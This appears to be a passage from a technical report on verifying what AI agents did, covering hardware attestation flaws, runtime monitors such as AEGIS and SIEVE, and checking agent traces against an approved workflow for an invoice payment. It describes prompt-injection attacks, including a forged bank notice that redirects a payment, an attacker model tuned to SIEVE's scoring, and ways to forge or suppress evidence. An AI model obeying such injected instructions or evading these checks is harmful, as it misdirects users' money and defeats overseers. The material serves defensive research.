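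Verifier software can issue a nonce and then fail to check it. Sokolov found this fault in Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, and reported it in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026). Veraison creates a nonce for each session and leaves checking it to a separate module, called a scheme, for each type of evidence. The tpm-enacttrust scheme checked the signature and the registers but not the nonce in the quote. Veraison still copied the session's nonce into its signed result, so the nonce appeared to have been checked.

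When Sokolov replayed an old TPM quote in a new session, the Veraison verifier returned "affirming", its verdict for good evidence, because it didn't compare the quote's nonce with the session's. The source code of a second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, also omits this comparison, though Sokolov didn't run that scheme. Three schemes for other hardware, including AMD SEV-SNP, do make the comparison. The experiment used an emulated TPM, but a real chip wouldn't have helped, because the fault is in the verifier.

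The repair needs one added line, which passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy, which compares that nonce with the session's. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in another. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that adds the line and replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy, so a builder who relies on it would have to add the comparison. The two nonces also arrive in slightly different text encodings, so a naive comparison could reject fresh evidence.

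Anyone can test whether a verifier accepts reused evidence, without reading its code, by submitting the same evidence in two sessions. The verifier should reject the second submission.

### Action evidence packages

Sokolov's design in *Hardware-rooted attestation* joins hardware evidence to an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it, which inputs and tool calls it used, and what the outcome was. The package resembles the trace of the invoice run. The verifier uses the package and the policy to decide whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. It separately uses the hardware evidence to decide whether the platform is attested, contested (the measurements don't match) or expired. The most revealing combination is an authorised action on a contested platform, because the record looks correct but the measurements indicate different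 software.

Sokolov tried this with an emulated TPM. One register contained a digest that stood for the model, and the qualifying data contained the nonce and a digest of the outcome. The four test cases came out as intended:

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| expected software, fresh nonce | attested |
| different digest for the model | contested |
| old quote, new nonce | expired |
| different outcome, valid quote | rejected |

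The experiment shows that the parts fit together, but it can't show that real hardware would resist an attack. It used a synthetic package and a minimal program in place of a full verifier, and it didn't measure an actual model.

The Veraison experiment used a full verifier, but it put the outcome's digest in a register and only the nonce in the qualifying data. Veraison accepted the original outcome and rejected both a changed outcome and a quote with one altered byte. Because the verifier compares registers with reference values that somebody has set in advance, this arrangement works only when the correct outcome is known beforehand, as in a demonstration with a fixed outcome. The invoice trace contains times and a bank receipt that nobody can predict, so the earlier arrangement suits it better, with the registers used for the known software and the qualifying data for the trace.

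In both versions, the software supplies the digest of the outcome. If an approved recorder has a bug that logs failed comparisons as matches, the hardware will still sign the digest of that false record.

### AEGIS

AEGIS also checks an agent while it runs, but it collects its evidence from the operating system instead of a security chip. Li, Niu and colleagues designed it for high-performance computers, where many users share machines and file systems (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). An attacker can leave a prompt injection in a shared file, and an agent that reads the file has all of its user's permissions.

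In AEGIS, each agent gets a signed profile of what its task permits: files, network addresses, tools, running time, and how much data it may send. The system ties the profile to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one. A collector on each machine watches the agent's system calls and, by default, signs a bundle of evidence every second. The bundle contains the agent's accesses, counts of data read and written, and a digest of the process state. A central verifier compares the bundles with the profile and can have the scheduler slow, suspend or end the job. It also issues random challenges to prevent delayed reports.

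Li, Niu and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median delay was about half a second, because the attacks started halfway through a one-second interval. By then, the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is little data but enough to contain an access key. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time, but the monitoring made file reads 28% slower in a worst-case test.

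In a separate simulated test, AEGIS again detected four out of four attacks, while the best of the simpler defences detected two. With its list of known injection patterns turned off, which is the default, AEGIS detected three. It raised no alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. Even if those actions were independent, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence.

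For the invoice agent, AEGIS could detect some channels that a log of tool calls misses. For example, it raises an alert when one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it. But the profile has no rule about the order of steps or the source of an argument. AEGIS would probably report a run as compliant even if it skipped the comparison or took the account number from the invoice, because the run would use the same files, tools and bank address as a correct one.

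The design also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the collector and the scheduler can be trusted, and the paper describes no hardware evidence for this. The assumption is reasonable for a computing centre protecting itself from hijacked agents, but a bank that distrusts the centre's operator would need remote attestation to cover the kernel and the collector as well.

### VET for agents that call remote models

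Many agents rent their model from another company, and measuring the operator's server gives no evidence about that company's machines. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), where VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces, starts from this situation. It treats the model provider and the tools as trustworthy and the host, which runs the agent's own program, as the attacker.

An Agent Identity Document records the agent's configuration. It lists the model and every tool, with the address of each and the method and key for checking its outputs. It also contains digests of the code that turns the agent's text into a web request and extracts the answer from the response. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so changing the model or a tool creates a different agent.

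A verifier checks one proof per call, then checks that the calls fit together. The tool must have received the arguments the model chose, and its result must appear in the model's next input. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination of proofs is sound if each proof is sound, but only against attackers whom all the methods can withstand.

For secret data, they recommend notarised transcripts of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In an ordinary TLS connection, the client can verify that it is talking to the right server, but it can't later prove to anyone else what the server sent, because both ends have the same session keys and the client could have invented the messages. In a notarised connection, the client and a notary carry out the client's side jointly, and neither can complete it alone. The notary doesn't see the contents. At the end, it signs a commitment to the transcript,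 and the client can reveal selected parts. In the invoice task, the company could reveal the total and the account from the purchase order and hide its database password.

The alternative is a proxy that runs in a trusted execution environment, forwards each request and signs what passed through. It is faster but handles everything in plain text, so if the hardware's protection fails, an attacker could read passwords as well as forge transcripts. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices.

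They measured the delay for requests of 500 bytes and responses of 1 KB:

| Model | Direct call | Proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The paper gives the overhead as typically under three times a direct call. That is true of short conversations, but by the 32nd message the factor was between 1.9 and 7.9, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The invoice task needs only a few model calls, so its overhead should stay near the lower end. Data limits could be a bigger obstacle, since the public notary in the tests accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session, which a long invoice and six tool descriptions could easily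 exceed. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB.

They also built a trading agent that gets market data through a proxy and notarises its model calls. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls went through a proxy too.

VET's assumptions leave several openings for a dishonest host or component:

- If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model, the transcript will be a genuine record of the cheaper model's answer.
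- If the notary's signing key leaks, whoever has it can forge transcripts.
- The host can delay or suppress outputs. It can also run the agent ten times and show the bank only the run it prefers.
- The scheme has no freshness check, so the host can present an old proof again. A builder could include the bank's nonce in each request and reveal that part of the transcript.

The Agent Identity Document also describes the agent rather than its task. An agent that follows instructions in a forged bank notice is still the declared agent, so its trace will pass unless the verifier also compares the trace with the approved graph.

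### Zero-knowledge proofs, re-execution and the choice between methods

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of integrity in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Computational integrity means that a particular program produced a given output from a given input. Data integrity means that the input came from a particular source, though the source may be wrong. Transcript proofs provide data integrity. If a purchase order lists the wrong account, a notarised transcript will prove only that the database returned that account.

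A zero-knowledge proof of execution provides the first kind. The builder translates the program into a circuit whose equations hold only if every operation was correct. The prover runs the program and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying those equations. The verifier can check this proof without repeating the computation. Many systems under this name produce short proofs but don't hide the values, as Allen and colleagues note. The authorisation prototype of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used the same kind of mathematics, but its proof covered permission to act, not what the agent then did.

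Such proofs would work for step C, which compares two numbers, but proving the language model's output would take far too much computation. Grigor and colleagues' notarised call to an 8-billion-parameter model took three seconds. They compare this with a proof for LeNet-5, an old image classifier with 61,000 parameters, which took about 15 seconds.

Re-execution means that someone else repeats a computation and compares the results. It works well for ordinary code. If the bank has the two totals from notarised transcripts, it can compare them itself without proof of step C. Language models are harder to repeat because they usually choose each word partly at random. In *Hardware-rooted attestation*, Sokolov notes that a repeat run would need the same settings and the same state of the random number generator. Even then the results can differ, because parallel processors may add numbers in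 a different order, which can change the rounding.

The costs below are mostly estimates by Grigor and colleagues:

| Method | What it establishes | Whom the verifier trusts | Cost | Covers the model's computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware running the component | the measured code ran in isolation and supplied the signed digest | chip maker, firmware, author of the code | about 1–1.3 times normal running time | yes, if the model runs inside and the measurement includes its files |
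| Proxy in trusted hardware | a named server sent this response | the same parties, plus the server | 1–20% more than a direct call | no |
| Notarised transcript | a named server sent this response | notary and server | about 1.2–1.8 times a direct call at first, up to 8 times in long sessions | no |
| Zero-knowledge proof | this program gives this output for this input | the cryptography and the author of the circuit | about 100–10,000 times normal running time | only for small models |
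| Re-execution | a repeat run gave the same output | the verifier itself, or an honest majority of a group | one full run per participant | only if the model's output is reproducible |

For the invoice, a sensible combination would be notarised transcripts for the two documents, a comparison by the bank, and trusted hardware for the recorder. The bank doesn't need to know how the model computed its answer if it can check every argument of the payment.

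### Recent failures of trusted hardware

All evidence from trusted hardware depends on trusting the hardware's maker. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), users of Intel TDX trust Intel's supply chain and firmware, and users of AMD SEV-SNP trust AMD's security processor and key distribution system. Several attacks published in 2026 broke a more specific assumption.

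In January, the StackWarp flaw in AMD processors undermined the assumption that a host can't interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), an attacker with control of the host could alter both control flow and data flow. The attacker could make a recorder skip a check even though the recorder's measurement was correct. AMD had already issued updates for most affected server processors in 2025.

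In April, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack that breaks SEV-SNP's security when the host controls the motherboard's firmware. SEV-SNP was supposed to withstand this, because AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could forge attestation reports without physical access, so a modified recorder could pass as the approved one. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors, and AMD's advisory lists updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

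AMD's EPYC Milan processors sign their reports with a key that depends on the firmware version, so that a report can prove that the machine has the latest fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which the chip derives these keys. A verifier can therefore no longer take a valid signature from a Milan processor as proof of updated firmware.

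Another assumption is that the machine with good evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS connection and that none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. This is a serious problem if the bank sends payment credentials over the connection. It matters less for the trace, because the evidence covers the trace's digest, whichever connection delivers it.

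*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a processor can read old data from encrypted memory without being able to detect that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attack requires brief physical access and control of the server's software, and the equipment costs less than $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, no simple software patch is possible, and Intel and AMD both replied that physical access is outside their threat models.

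That reply helps a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre, but not the bank if the operator owns the server, because the operator is the suspect and has unrestricted physical access. The bank could require the recorder to run at a hosting company independent of the operator, but it would then have to trust that company's staff.

The verifier's policy should also specify which processor models and firmware versions it accepts, and it needs to change when researchers publish a new flaw. If the bank keeps the original evidence as well as the verdict, it can find and re-examine the traces that came from an affected processor. A co-signature from the bank or an entry in an outside log remains useful for those traces, because neither depends on that processor.

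## Checking that the steps ran in a permitted order

Once the bank accepts that the approved recorder wrote the trace for invoice 2087, its verifier can compare the trace with the graph. The verifier can first check the order of the steps, then separately check the source of each value.

The simplest check compares the tool names in the trace with one expected list. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of tests that developers run when they build a Java agent, has two modes for this check. Strict mode requires the two lists to be identical, while relaxed mode allows other calls between the expected tools as long as those tools appear in the right order. Developers can also forbid certain tools or allow only one call to a tool.

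Neither mode works for the invoice task. If the expected list is read_invoice, read_order, compare, pay and send_email, strict mode rejects a correct run in which the agent had to read the purchase order twice. Relaxed mode accepts that run, but it also accepts a run in which the agent paid even though the totals differed, because it checks only tool names.

A verifier that checks the trace against the approved graph can handle retries and branches. It can look up a hash of the path in a list of permitted hashes, replay the trace over the graph, or compute the smallest set of edits that would make the trace fit the graph.

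### Looking up a hash of the path

For the lookup, the verifier prepares its list before any run:

1. Follow every permitted path through the graph, from the start to an end.
2. For each path s_1, …, s_n, compute p_i = H(p_(i−1) || s_i), starting from p_0 = 0.
3. Store the final value p_n.

During the run, the recorder computes the same chain and signs the result together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier checks the signature and looks for p_n in its list.

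Each s_i contains only the name of a step. The digest h_7 from the trace wouldn't work here because it depends on times, amounts and random salts, so it differs in every run.

For one invoice, the list is short. The agent reads the purchase order in one, two or three attempts and then either pays or asks the user, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 paths. (A seventh path ends after three failed reads.) But if the agent handles ten invoices in sequence, each of the six paths for the first invoice can precede each of the six for the second, and so on. Even without the seventh path, that makes

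6^10 = 60,466,176 paths

At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up about 1.9 gigabytes. For twenty invoices, it would take up about 117 petabytes, although the graph would have only twice as many steps. The verifier also can't tell from an unknown hash which step was wrong.

### How embedded systems met the problem

C-FLAT (Abera et al., 2016) used hash lookup to attest programs on small embedded devices. The nodes of its graph are blocks of machine instructions that end in a branch. Loops made the number of hashes grow rapidly, as the ten invoices did, because each number of repetitions produced a new hash.

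C-FLAT treats a loop as a separate program. When execution enters the loop, C-FLAT saves the current hash and starts a new one from zero. After each repetition, the new hash identifies the path through the loop, and C-FLAT increases a counter for that path. When the loop ends, C-FLAT continues from the saved hash and adds the loop's hashes and counters to the signed report.

For the ten invoices, the verifier would then need only the hashes for one invoice. But the counters record how often each path occurred but not when. Suppose invoice 4 matches its purchase order and invoice 5 doesn't. An agent that paid invoice 5 and asked about invoice 4 would produce the same counts as one that paid invoice 4 and asked about invoice 5.

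Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the control program of a syringe pump, which had 13,000 instructions and 20 loops. The quantity of fluid only determined how often one loop repeated, so the final hash was the same for every quantity, but a verifier could detect an overdose from the loop's counter. The prototype built its list of legitimate paths by tracing test runs, so the list would omit any legitimate path that no test had covered.

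C-FLAT slowed the pump's program because it rewrote every branch to call the measuring code. *LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) moved the measurement into a circuit beside the processor. The circuit reads each branch as it executes, hashes each distinct path through a loop once, and counts the repetitions. In simulations with a RISC-V processor, unmodified programs ran at full speed. The circuit added about 20% to the chip's logic, and its memory limited it to 16 branches per loop path and three levels of nested loops.

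*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) objects that the list of permitted hashes can never be complete, even for small programs. Its system records part of the path without hashing it, so that the verifier can reconstruct the path. The system writes to a trace one bit for each conditional branch and the address for each jump or call whose destination the program computes while running. Returns from subroutines are much more frequent, so OAT adds them to a single hash.

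The verifier walks through the program's graph and reads the next trace entry wherever the path could fork. It keeps its own list of where each subroutine should return and computes the hash of the returns as it goes. It rejects the run if an address isn't permitted, if the next entry is the wrong kind, or if the two hashes differ at the end.

In five embedded programs, OAT's traces averaged 2.24% of the size they would have been with the returns written out, which Sun and colleagues report as a 97% saving. The syringe pump's trace shrank from 42,941 bytes to 69. The saving is relative to a full trace, not to C-FLAT. The programs ran 2.7% slower on average, and verification took about two seconds.

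OAT also checks critical data, because an attacker who changes a variable that decides a branch can send the program down a permitted path that it shouldn't have taken. Each time the program sets a critical variable, OAT copies the value into protected memory, and it compares the variable with that copy whenever the program uses it. The compiler finds the variables that decide branches, and the developer can mark others, such as the dose. In the invoice task, a check like this would detect someone overwriting the account number in memory between B and D. It wouldn't detect an agent that took the number from the forged bank notice, because the number didn't change after it was set.

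C-FLAT and OAT switched into protected hardware at every event they measured. Their test cases had at most a few thousand events. In *Whole-Program Control-Flow Path Attestation*, Yadav and Ganapathy (2023) counted the events in complete runs of 15 benchmark programs and often found hundreds of millions. They estimated that either method would make most of the programs more than 1,000 times slower. Their own system, Blast, writes to a log in ordinary memory and adds checks that stop the program from tampering with it. When half of the log is full, a hash of it goes to the protected hardware. The average slowdown was 67%.

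Blast also reduces the number of log entries with a method from program profiling called Ball-Larus numbering. It works backwards from the ends of the graph and counts how many ways there are to finish from each step. It then assigns a number to each transition, so that the sum along a path identifies the path. For the invoice, with the three attempts at B written as separate steps, the numbers are:

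| Step | Ways to finish from here | Number added on each transition |
|---|---|---|
| E, F or the end after a third failure | 1 | none |
| D | 1 | to E: 0 |
| C | 2 | to D: 0; to F: 1 |
| B, attempt 3 | 3 | to C: 0; to the end: 2 |
| B, attempt 2 | 5 | to C: 0; to attempt 3: 2 |
| B, attempt 1 | 7 | to C: 0; to attempt 2: 2 |

Each of the seven paths has a different sum, from 0 to 6. A run that pays after one failed read, for example, adds 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. Ten invoices produce ten of these numbers in order, so the verifier can tell which invoices the agent paid and which it asked about.

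Blast can send either a hash of the log or the full log, compressed. Yadav and Ganapathy recommend the full log when the verifier has no stored hash for an input, when the number of loop iterations can't be predicted, or when the program doesn't always behave the same way. The last two conditions often apply to agents.

### Replaying the trace

An agent's verifier has little reason to compress the path. The invoice trace has seven records, and the verifier needs their contents anyway to check the values. It can replay them directly:

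1. Start at the beginning of the graph, with all attempt counts at zero.
2. Take the next record. If the graph has no transition from the current position to this step, or the step has reached its limit, report a deviation and stop.
3. Test the transition's condition against the recorded values. If it isn't met, report a deviation and stop.
4. Move to the new position, increase the step's count and go back to 2.
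5. At the closing record, accept the run only if the graph allows it to end there.

For the run in which the first attempt to read the purchase order failed, the replay looks like this:

| Record | Step and result | What the graph permits next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, invoice read | B |
| 2 | B, attempt 1, failed | B, with two attempts left |
| 3 | B, attempt 2, succeeded | C |
| 4 | C, match = true | D |
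| 5 | D, paid | E |
| 6 | E, sent | end |
| 7 | closing record | nothing |

If an injected instruction had made the agent skip the comparison, record 4 would be a payment. The replay would stop there, because the graph permits only C at that point.

In step 3 of the algorithm, the verifier should compare the two totals itself instead of relying on "match = true" in record 4.

Replay takes one pass over the trace. Ten invoices produce at most 70 step records, and for each record the verifier checks only the transitions that leave the current position, so it never has to list the 60 million paths. If a record could match more than one position in the graph, the verifier keeps them all and drops those that later records rule out.

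### Computing the smallest set of edits

A replay stops at the first record that doesn't fit, so it doesn't show how different the rest of the run was. Process mining, a field that studies business processes through their event logs, has a method for measuring this difference, called conformance checking. One common form finds the permitted path closest to the trace.

Let c(i, v) be the lowest cost of explaining the first i records and ending at position v in the graph. The search starts with c(0, start) = 0 and can make three kinds of move:

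- If the next record is a step that leads from v to w, go to (i + 1, w) at no cost.
- Treat the next record as an extra one and go to (i + 1, v) at a cost of 1.
- Assume that a step leading from v to w is missing from the trace and go to (i, w) at a cost of 1.

A shortest-path algorithm such as Dijkstra's then finds the path with the lowest total weight that reaches the end of the graph and uses all n records. The extra and missing steps along that path are the edits.

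The number of edits is a poor measure of harm:

| Trace | Smallest edit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | add C | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, D, E | remove one D | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, E, E | remove one E | 1 |

In the first run the agent paid without a comparison, in the second it paid twice, and in the third it sent the receipt twice. A verifier that allowed one edit would accept all three. The approver could set a much higher penalty for edits that involve C or D, but for a payment it is simpler to allow no edits. Conformance checking is more useful afterwards, when somebody has to explain a rejected run or find the most common deviations in thousands of them. A missing C in its output can mean that the agent skipped the comparison or that the recorder lost the record, and the algorithm can't distinguish between the two.

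The search also takes more computation than a replay because it checks many combinations of record and position, but the amount is still tiny for one invoice.

### SIEVE: fixed rules first, then a model

Liang and colleagues designed SIEVE for tasks in which a correct agent may have to leave the planned path. SIEVE checks each call before it runs, first with fixed rules and then, if the rules are inconclusive, with a language model. This account follows the August 2026 version.

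A step is enabled when the steps it requires are complete and it isn't complete itself. For a proposed call to tool τ, SIEVE collects the enabled steps that use this tool:

M = {v ∈ Enabled(G) : tool(v) = τ}

If M contains exactly one step, SIEVE compares the call's arguments with that step's bindings, the rules for where each value must come from. The check has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Example from the invoice |
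|---|---|---|
| Pass | one matching step, and every argument equals its expected value | the agent compares the two totals after reading both documents |
| Deviation | no matching step, or an argument differs from its expected value | the agent pays straight after B, or pays the account from the forged notice |
| Unresolved | several matching steps, or an argument without an exact expected value | the agent sends an email whose text a model wrote |

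A call that passes runs at once, and the others go to the model. Under the stated rule, whether a step is enabled depends only on whether earlier steps are complete. The planner can attach conditions such as "On success" to a transition, but a comparison call can succeed and still return "match = false". A builder would have to make sure that step D stays disabled in that case.

For an unresolved or deviating call, SIEVE computes a score:

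S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the user's request. Necessity is the model's judgment of whether the task requires the call. Source and risk had fixed values in the experiments, and a bank transfer had the highest risk, 1.0. SIEVE approves calls with scores of 0.8 or above, blocks those with scores of 0.5 or below, and asks the user about those in between.

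A transfer can therefore score at most 0.9. If the model's ten-point rating is divided by ten, a rating of 8 gives at most 0.76, so SIEVE would ask the user. A rating of 9 could be enough for approval. The decision depends mostly on the model's rating. In an ablation with Kimi K2, removing the necessity score raised the attack success rate from 0.53% to 4.95%.

When the model or the user approves a deviation, SIEVE adds the call to the graph. This makes sense for an assistant that has to adapt, but a verifier can no longer report that the run kept to the graph the approver signed. It should report which calls passed the fixed rules and which ones a model approved. The model may have approved many of them. SIEVE consulted its model 2.05 times per task, compared with 3.60 when every monitored call went to the model, so the fixed rules settled less than half of the calls.

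### AgentLure and the results for SIEVE

SIEVE's main test was AgentLure, a benchmark that Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built in *ARGUS* for tasks that the user's request doesn't fully specify. The attacker's text also fits the task, such as a demand for a service fee when the user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that earlier benchmarks lacked such tasks. In those benchmarks, the agent's next action usually followed from the user's request alone, so attackers could reuse the same text across tasks.

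AgentLure has ten tasks in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack) and eight types of attack on every task, which makes 320 cases:

| Type of attack | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Tool | the agent chooses the wrong tool |
| Argument | the agent passes the attacker's value to the right tool |
| Condition | the agent believes a false condition and takes the wrong branch |
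| Reasoning | the agent decides on the basis of the attacker's evidence or criteria |
| Memory | harmful text in the agent's memory affects a later task |
| Handoff | one agent passes misleading instructions to another |
| Skill | an installed set of instructions contains a harmful step |
| Workflow | a changed procedure makes the attacker's step look valid |

The false claim that the accounts department has already compared the invoice is a condition attack, and the forged bank notice is an argument attack. Four experienced users of agents wrote the cases, and two of the researchers checked them and sent 23 back for revision.

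Liang and colleagues ran AgentLure with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model. They compared SIEVE with IPIGuard, whose fixed graph of tool calls is stricter, with DRIFT, which derives rules from the user's request and checks departures from them, and with ARGUS, the defence by Weng and colleagues, which looks for trustworthy evidence behind each action:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Rate for the worst type of attack | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
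|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 15.0% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 20.0% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 17.5% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

SIEVE has the best balance of security and task completion in this table, but the counts differ only slightly. It let through 19 attacks and DRIFT let through 21. Of just 40 tasks without attacks, SIEVE completed 39 and ARGUS 36. Weng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.8% for ARGUS in their own tests, but they used GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, so that figure can't be compared with SIEVE's 5.94%.

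With other models, SIEVE reduced the rate from 21.56% to 4.69% for Kimi K2.6 and from 22.5% to 2.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. The GPT-5.4 mini agent also completed fewer tasks under attack with SIEVE (20.6%) than without it (31.9%).

On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE's average attack success rate of 0.34% covers four ways of wording the attack. Three of them worked in fewer than 3% of runs even without a defence, so the fourth, a message written as if it came from the user, tests the defence best. SIEVE reduced its success rate from 41.31% to 0.84%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls, reduced it to 0.63%, but with MELON the agent completed only 72.16% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 87.63% with SIEVE. Three simpler defences averaged between 2.27% and 12.36% across the four wordings.

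Liang and colleagues also gave an attacking model SIEVE's scoring rules and a record of how SIEVE had judged the original attack. The model rewrote each attack once, which raised the success rate on AgentLure from 5.94% to 7.5%. An attacker who could try repeatedly would probably do better.

No tool, argument or condition attack succeeded against SIEVE on AgentLure, but with only 40 cases of each type, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Seventeen of the 19 successful attacks used handoffs, skills or workflows. In all 19, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, and the attacker had replaced those instructions completely. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, and the altered event told it to share a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE approved the call. The agent had no authentic version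 of the event to compare it with, and a person reading the trace would have had the same difficulty.

### Parallel steps, retries and sub-agents

The invoice graph has the agent read the two documents one after the other, but the agent could also read them at the same time. The graph would then require only that A and B both finish before C starts. Two reads have two permitted orders and ten have 3,628,800, which is another reason not to keep a list of hashes. Replay needs a small change. The verifier keeps the set of completed steps instead of a single position, and accepts a step if everything it requires is in the set. Each record must name every step that its own step depended on, because the order of the records may only reflect which result reached the recorder first.

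If ten parallel calls use the same tool, SIEVE finds several matching steps and sends each call to its model until only one matching step is left. A verifier could avoid most of these model queries by comparing fixed arguments first, since a call for invoice 2087 can't belong to the step for invoice 2088.

The verifier should limit the number of retries and check the reason for each one. The graph permits a second attempt at B only after a failure, so the verifier should reject one that follows a successful read. Otherwise, an operator could read the purchase order repeatedly until it contained a convenient account number. A dishonest operator could still record a successful read as a failure, so it helps if the database signs its error messages too. In SIEVE, a completed step is no longer enabled. If a failed read counts as completed, the next attempt is a deviation. Otherwise, the rule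 doesn't limit the number of attempts. A builder could write the three attempts as separate steps, but would then need a binding that selects the successful one.

Payments are different because the money may already have left if the connection breaks before the bank replies. The graph allows one attempt at D, so a second is a violation even if the record of the first shows an error. Only the bank's own records can confirm whether the first payment went through.

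An agent may also delegate the comparison to a sub-agent that makes several tool calls. The approver can then give the sub-agent a separate graph and treat all of its work as step C. During the replay, the verifier stores its position in the main graph, replays the sub-agent's trace, and returns to the stored position. C-FLAT and OAT likewise match subroutine calls with their returns. If one sub-agent compares several invoices, each result must be applied to the correct invoice, or a match for invoice 2088 could release the payment for 2087. Including the digest of the calling record in the sub-agent's trace links the trace to that call.

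If the sub-agent belongs to another company that supplies only a signed result, the verifier can check the main graph but not the order of steps inside the sub-agent. The approver should decide beforehand whether a signed result is enough, as it would be for an ordinary tool.

### When the order cannot be determined

Suppose record 4 is missing from the trace, but its digest h_4 survives in an outside log. The verifier can still check the signatures on the later records and establish that exactly one record is missing. It can then compare everything that record could have contained with the graph. If none of the possibilities fits, the run did not follow the graph. If some fit and others don't, the correct verdict is "cannot be determined".

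| Evidence | Verdict on the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace in which D directly follows B | violation | there is no gap that could contain C |
| Record 1 is A, record 2 is missing, record 3 is D | violation | one record can't contain both B and C |
| Record 3 is a successful B, record 4 is missing, record 5 is D | cannot be determined | the missing record could be a match, a mismatch or a different step |
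| Complete trace, but the verifier can't see the two totals | cannot be determined, unless it trusts the recorded match | it can't repeat the test that decided the branch |
| Correct up to D, with no closing record | correct up to the payment; the rest cannot be determined | later steps may be missing, including a second payment |
| Unknown path hash, with a list built from test runs | cannot be determined | the tests may have missed a permitted path |

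The verifier cannot pass a run with a missing record unless other evidence fills the gap, because the missing record could contain a forbidden step. For example, if an independent service ran the comparison and kept its signed result, the verifier can use that result in place of record 4 and continue the replay.

When SIEVE returns "unresolved", it passes the decision to a model, which approves the call, blocks it or asks the user. That is reasonable for an agent that has to keep working, but a verifier that examines a finished run can leave the question open and answer "cannot be determined". For the 19 successful attacks on AgentLure, that would have been the right answer to whether the instructions were genuine.

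The bank should hold the payment until somebody supplies the missing evidence. If the bank treated an undetermined run as a pass, an operator who had skipped the comparison could get the money by deleting one record.

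## Checking where each value came from

The replay checks which steps ran and in what order, so it can pass a run that paid a thief. Suppose invoice 2087 contains the forged notice about a new bank account, and the agent believes it. The purchase order gives an account ending in 4417, and the notice gives one ending in 9026:

| Record | Step | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | invoice 2087 | total 1,840; text with an account ending in 9026 |
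| 2 | B, attempt 1 | invoice 2087 | failed |
| 3 | B, attempt 2 | invoice 2087 | total 1,840; account ending in 4417 |
| 4 | C | 1,840 and 1,840 | match = true |
| 5 | D | 1,840 to the account ending in 9026 | bank's receipt |
| 6 | E | receipt to the user | sent |
| 7 | closing record | none | six steps, complete |

Every transition is in the approved graph, no step exceeds its limit, and the totals match. The fault is in record 5, where the agent paid the account given in the notice.

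### Comparing the value with the one the graph names

The binding for the account is Field(B, account), and the successful attempt at B is record 3. The verifier therefore computes

expected(D, account) = result(3)[account] = …4417

and compares this with the account in record 5, which ends in 9026. The two differ, so it rejects the run. The check doesn't rely on what record 5 lists as the source of the account. If the recorder had wrongly listed record 3 there, the values would still differ.

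Salted digests complicate the comparison because the same account number hashed with two salts gives two digests. The recorder can give the verifier the account number and both salts, or it can copy the digest along with the value, so that an account number copied from B to D keeps the digest it had in B. The second method keeps the number secret, but the verifier has to rely on the recorder to have sent the bank the same number that was hashed. Amounts also need a common format, or the verifier will reject "1,840.00" as a mismatch for 1840.

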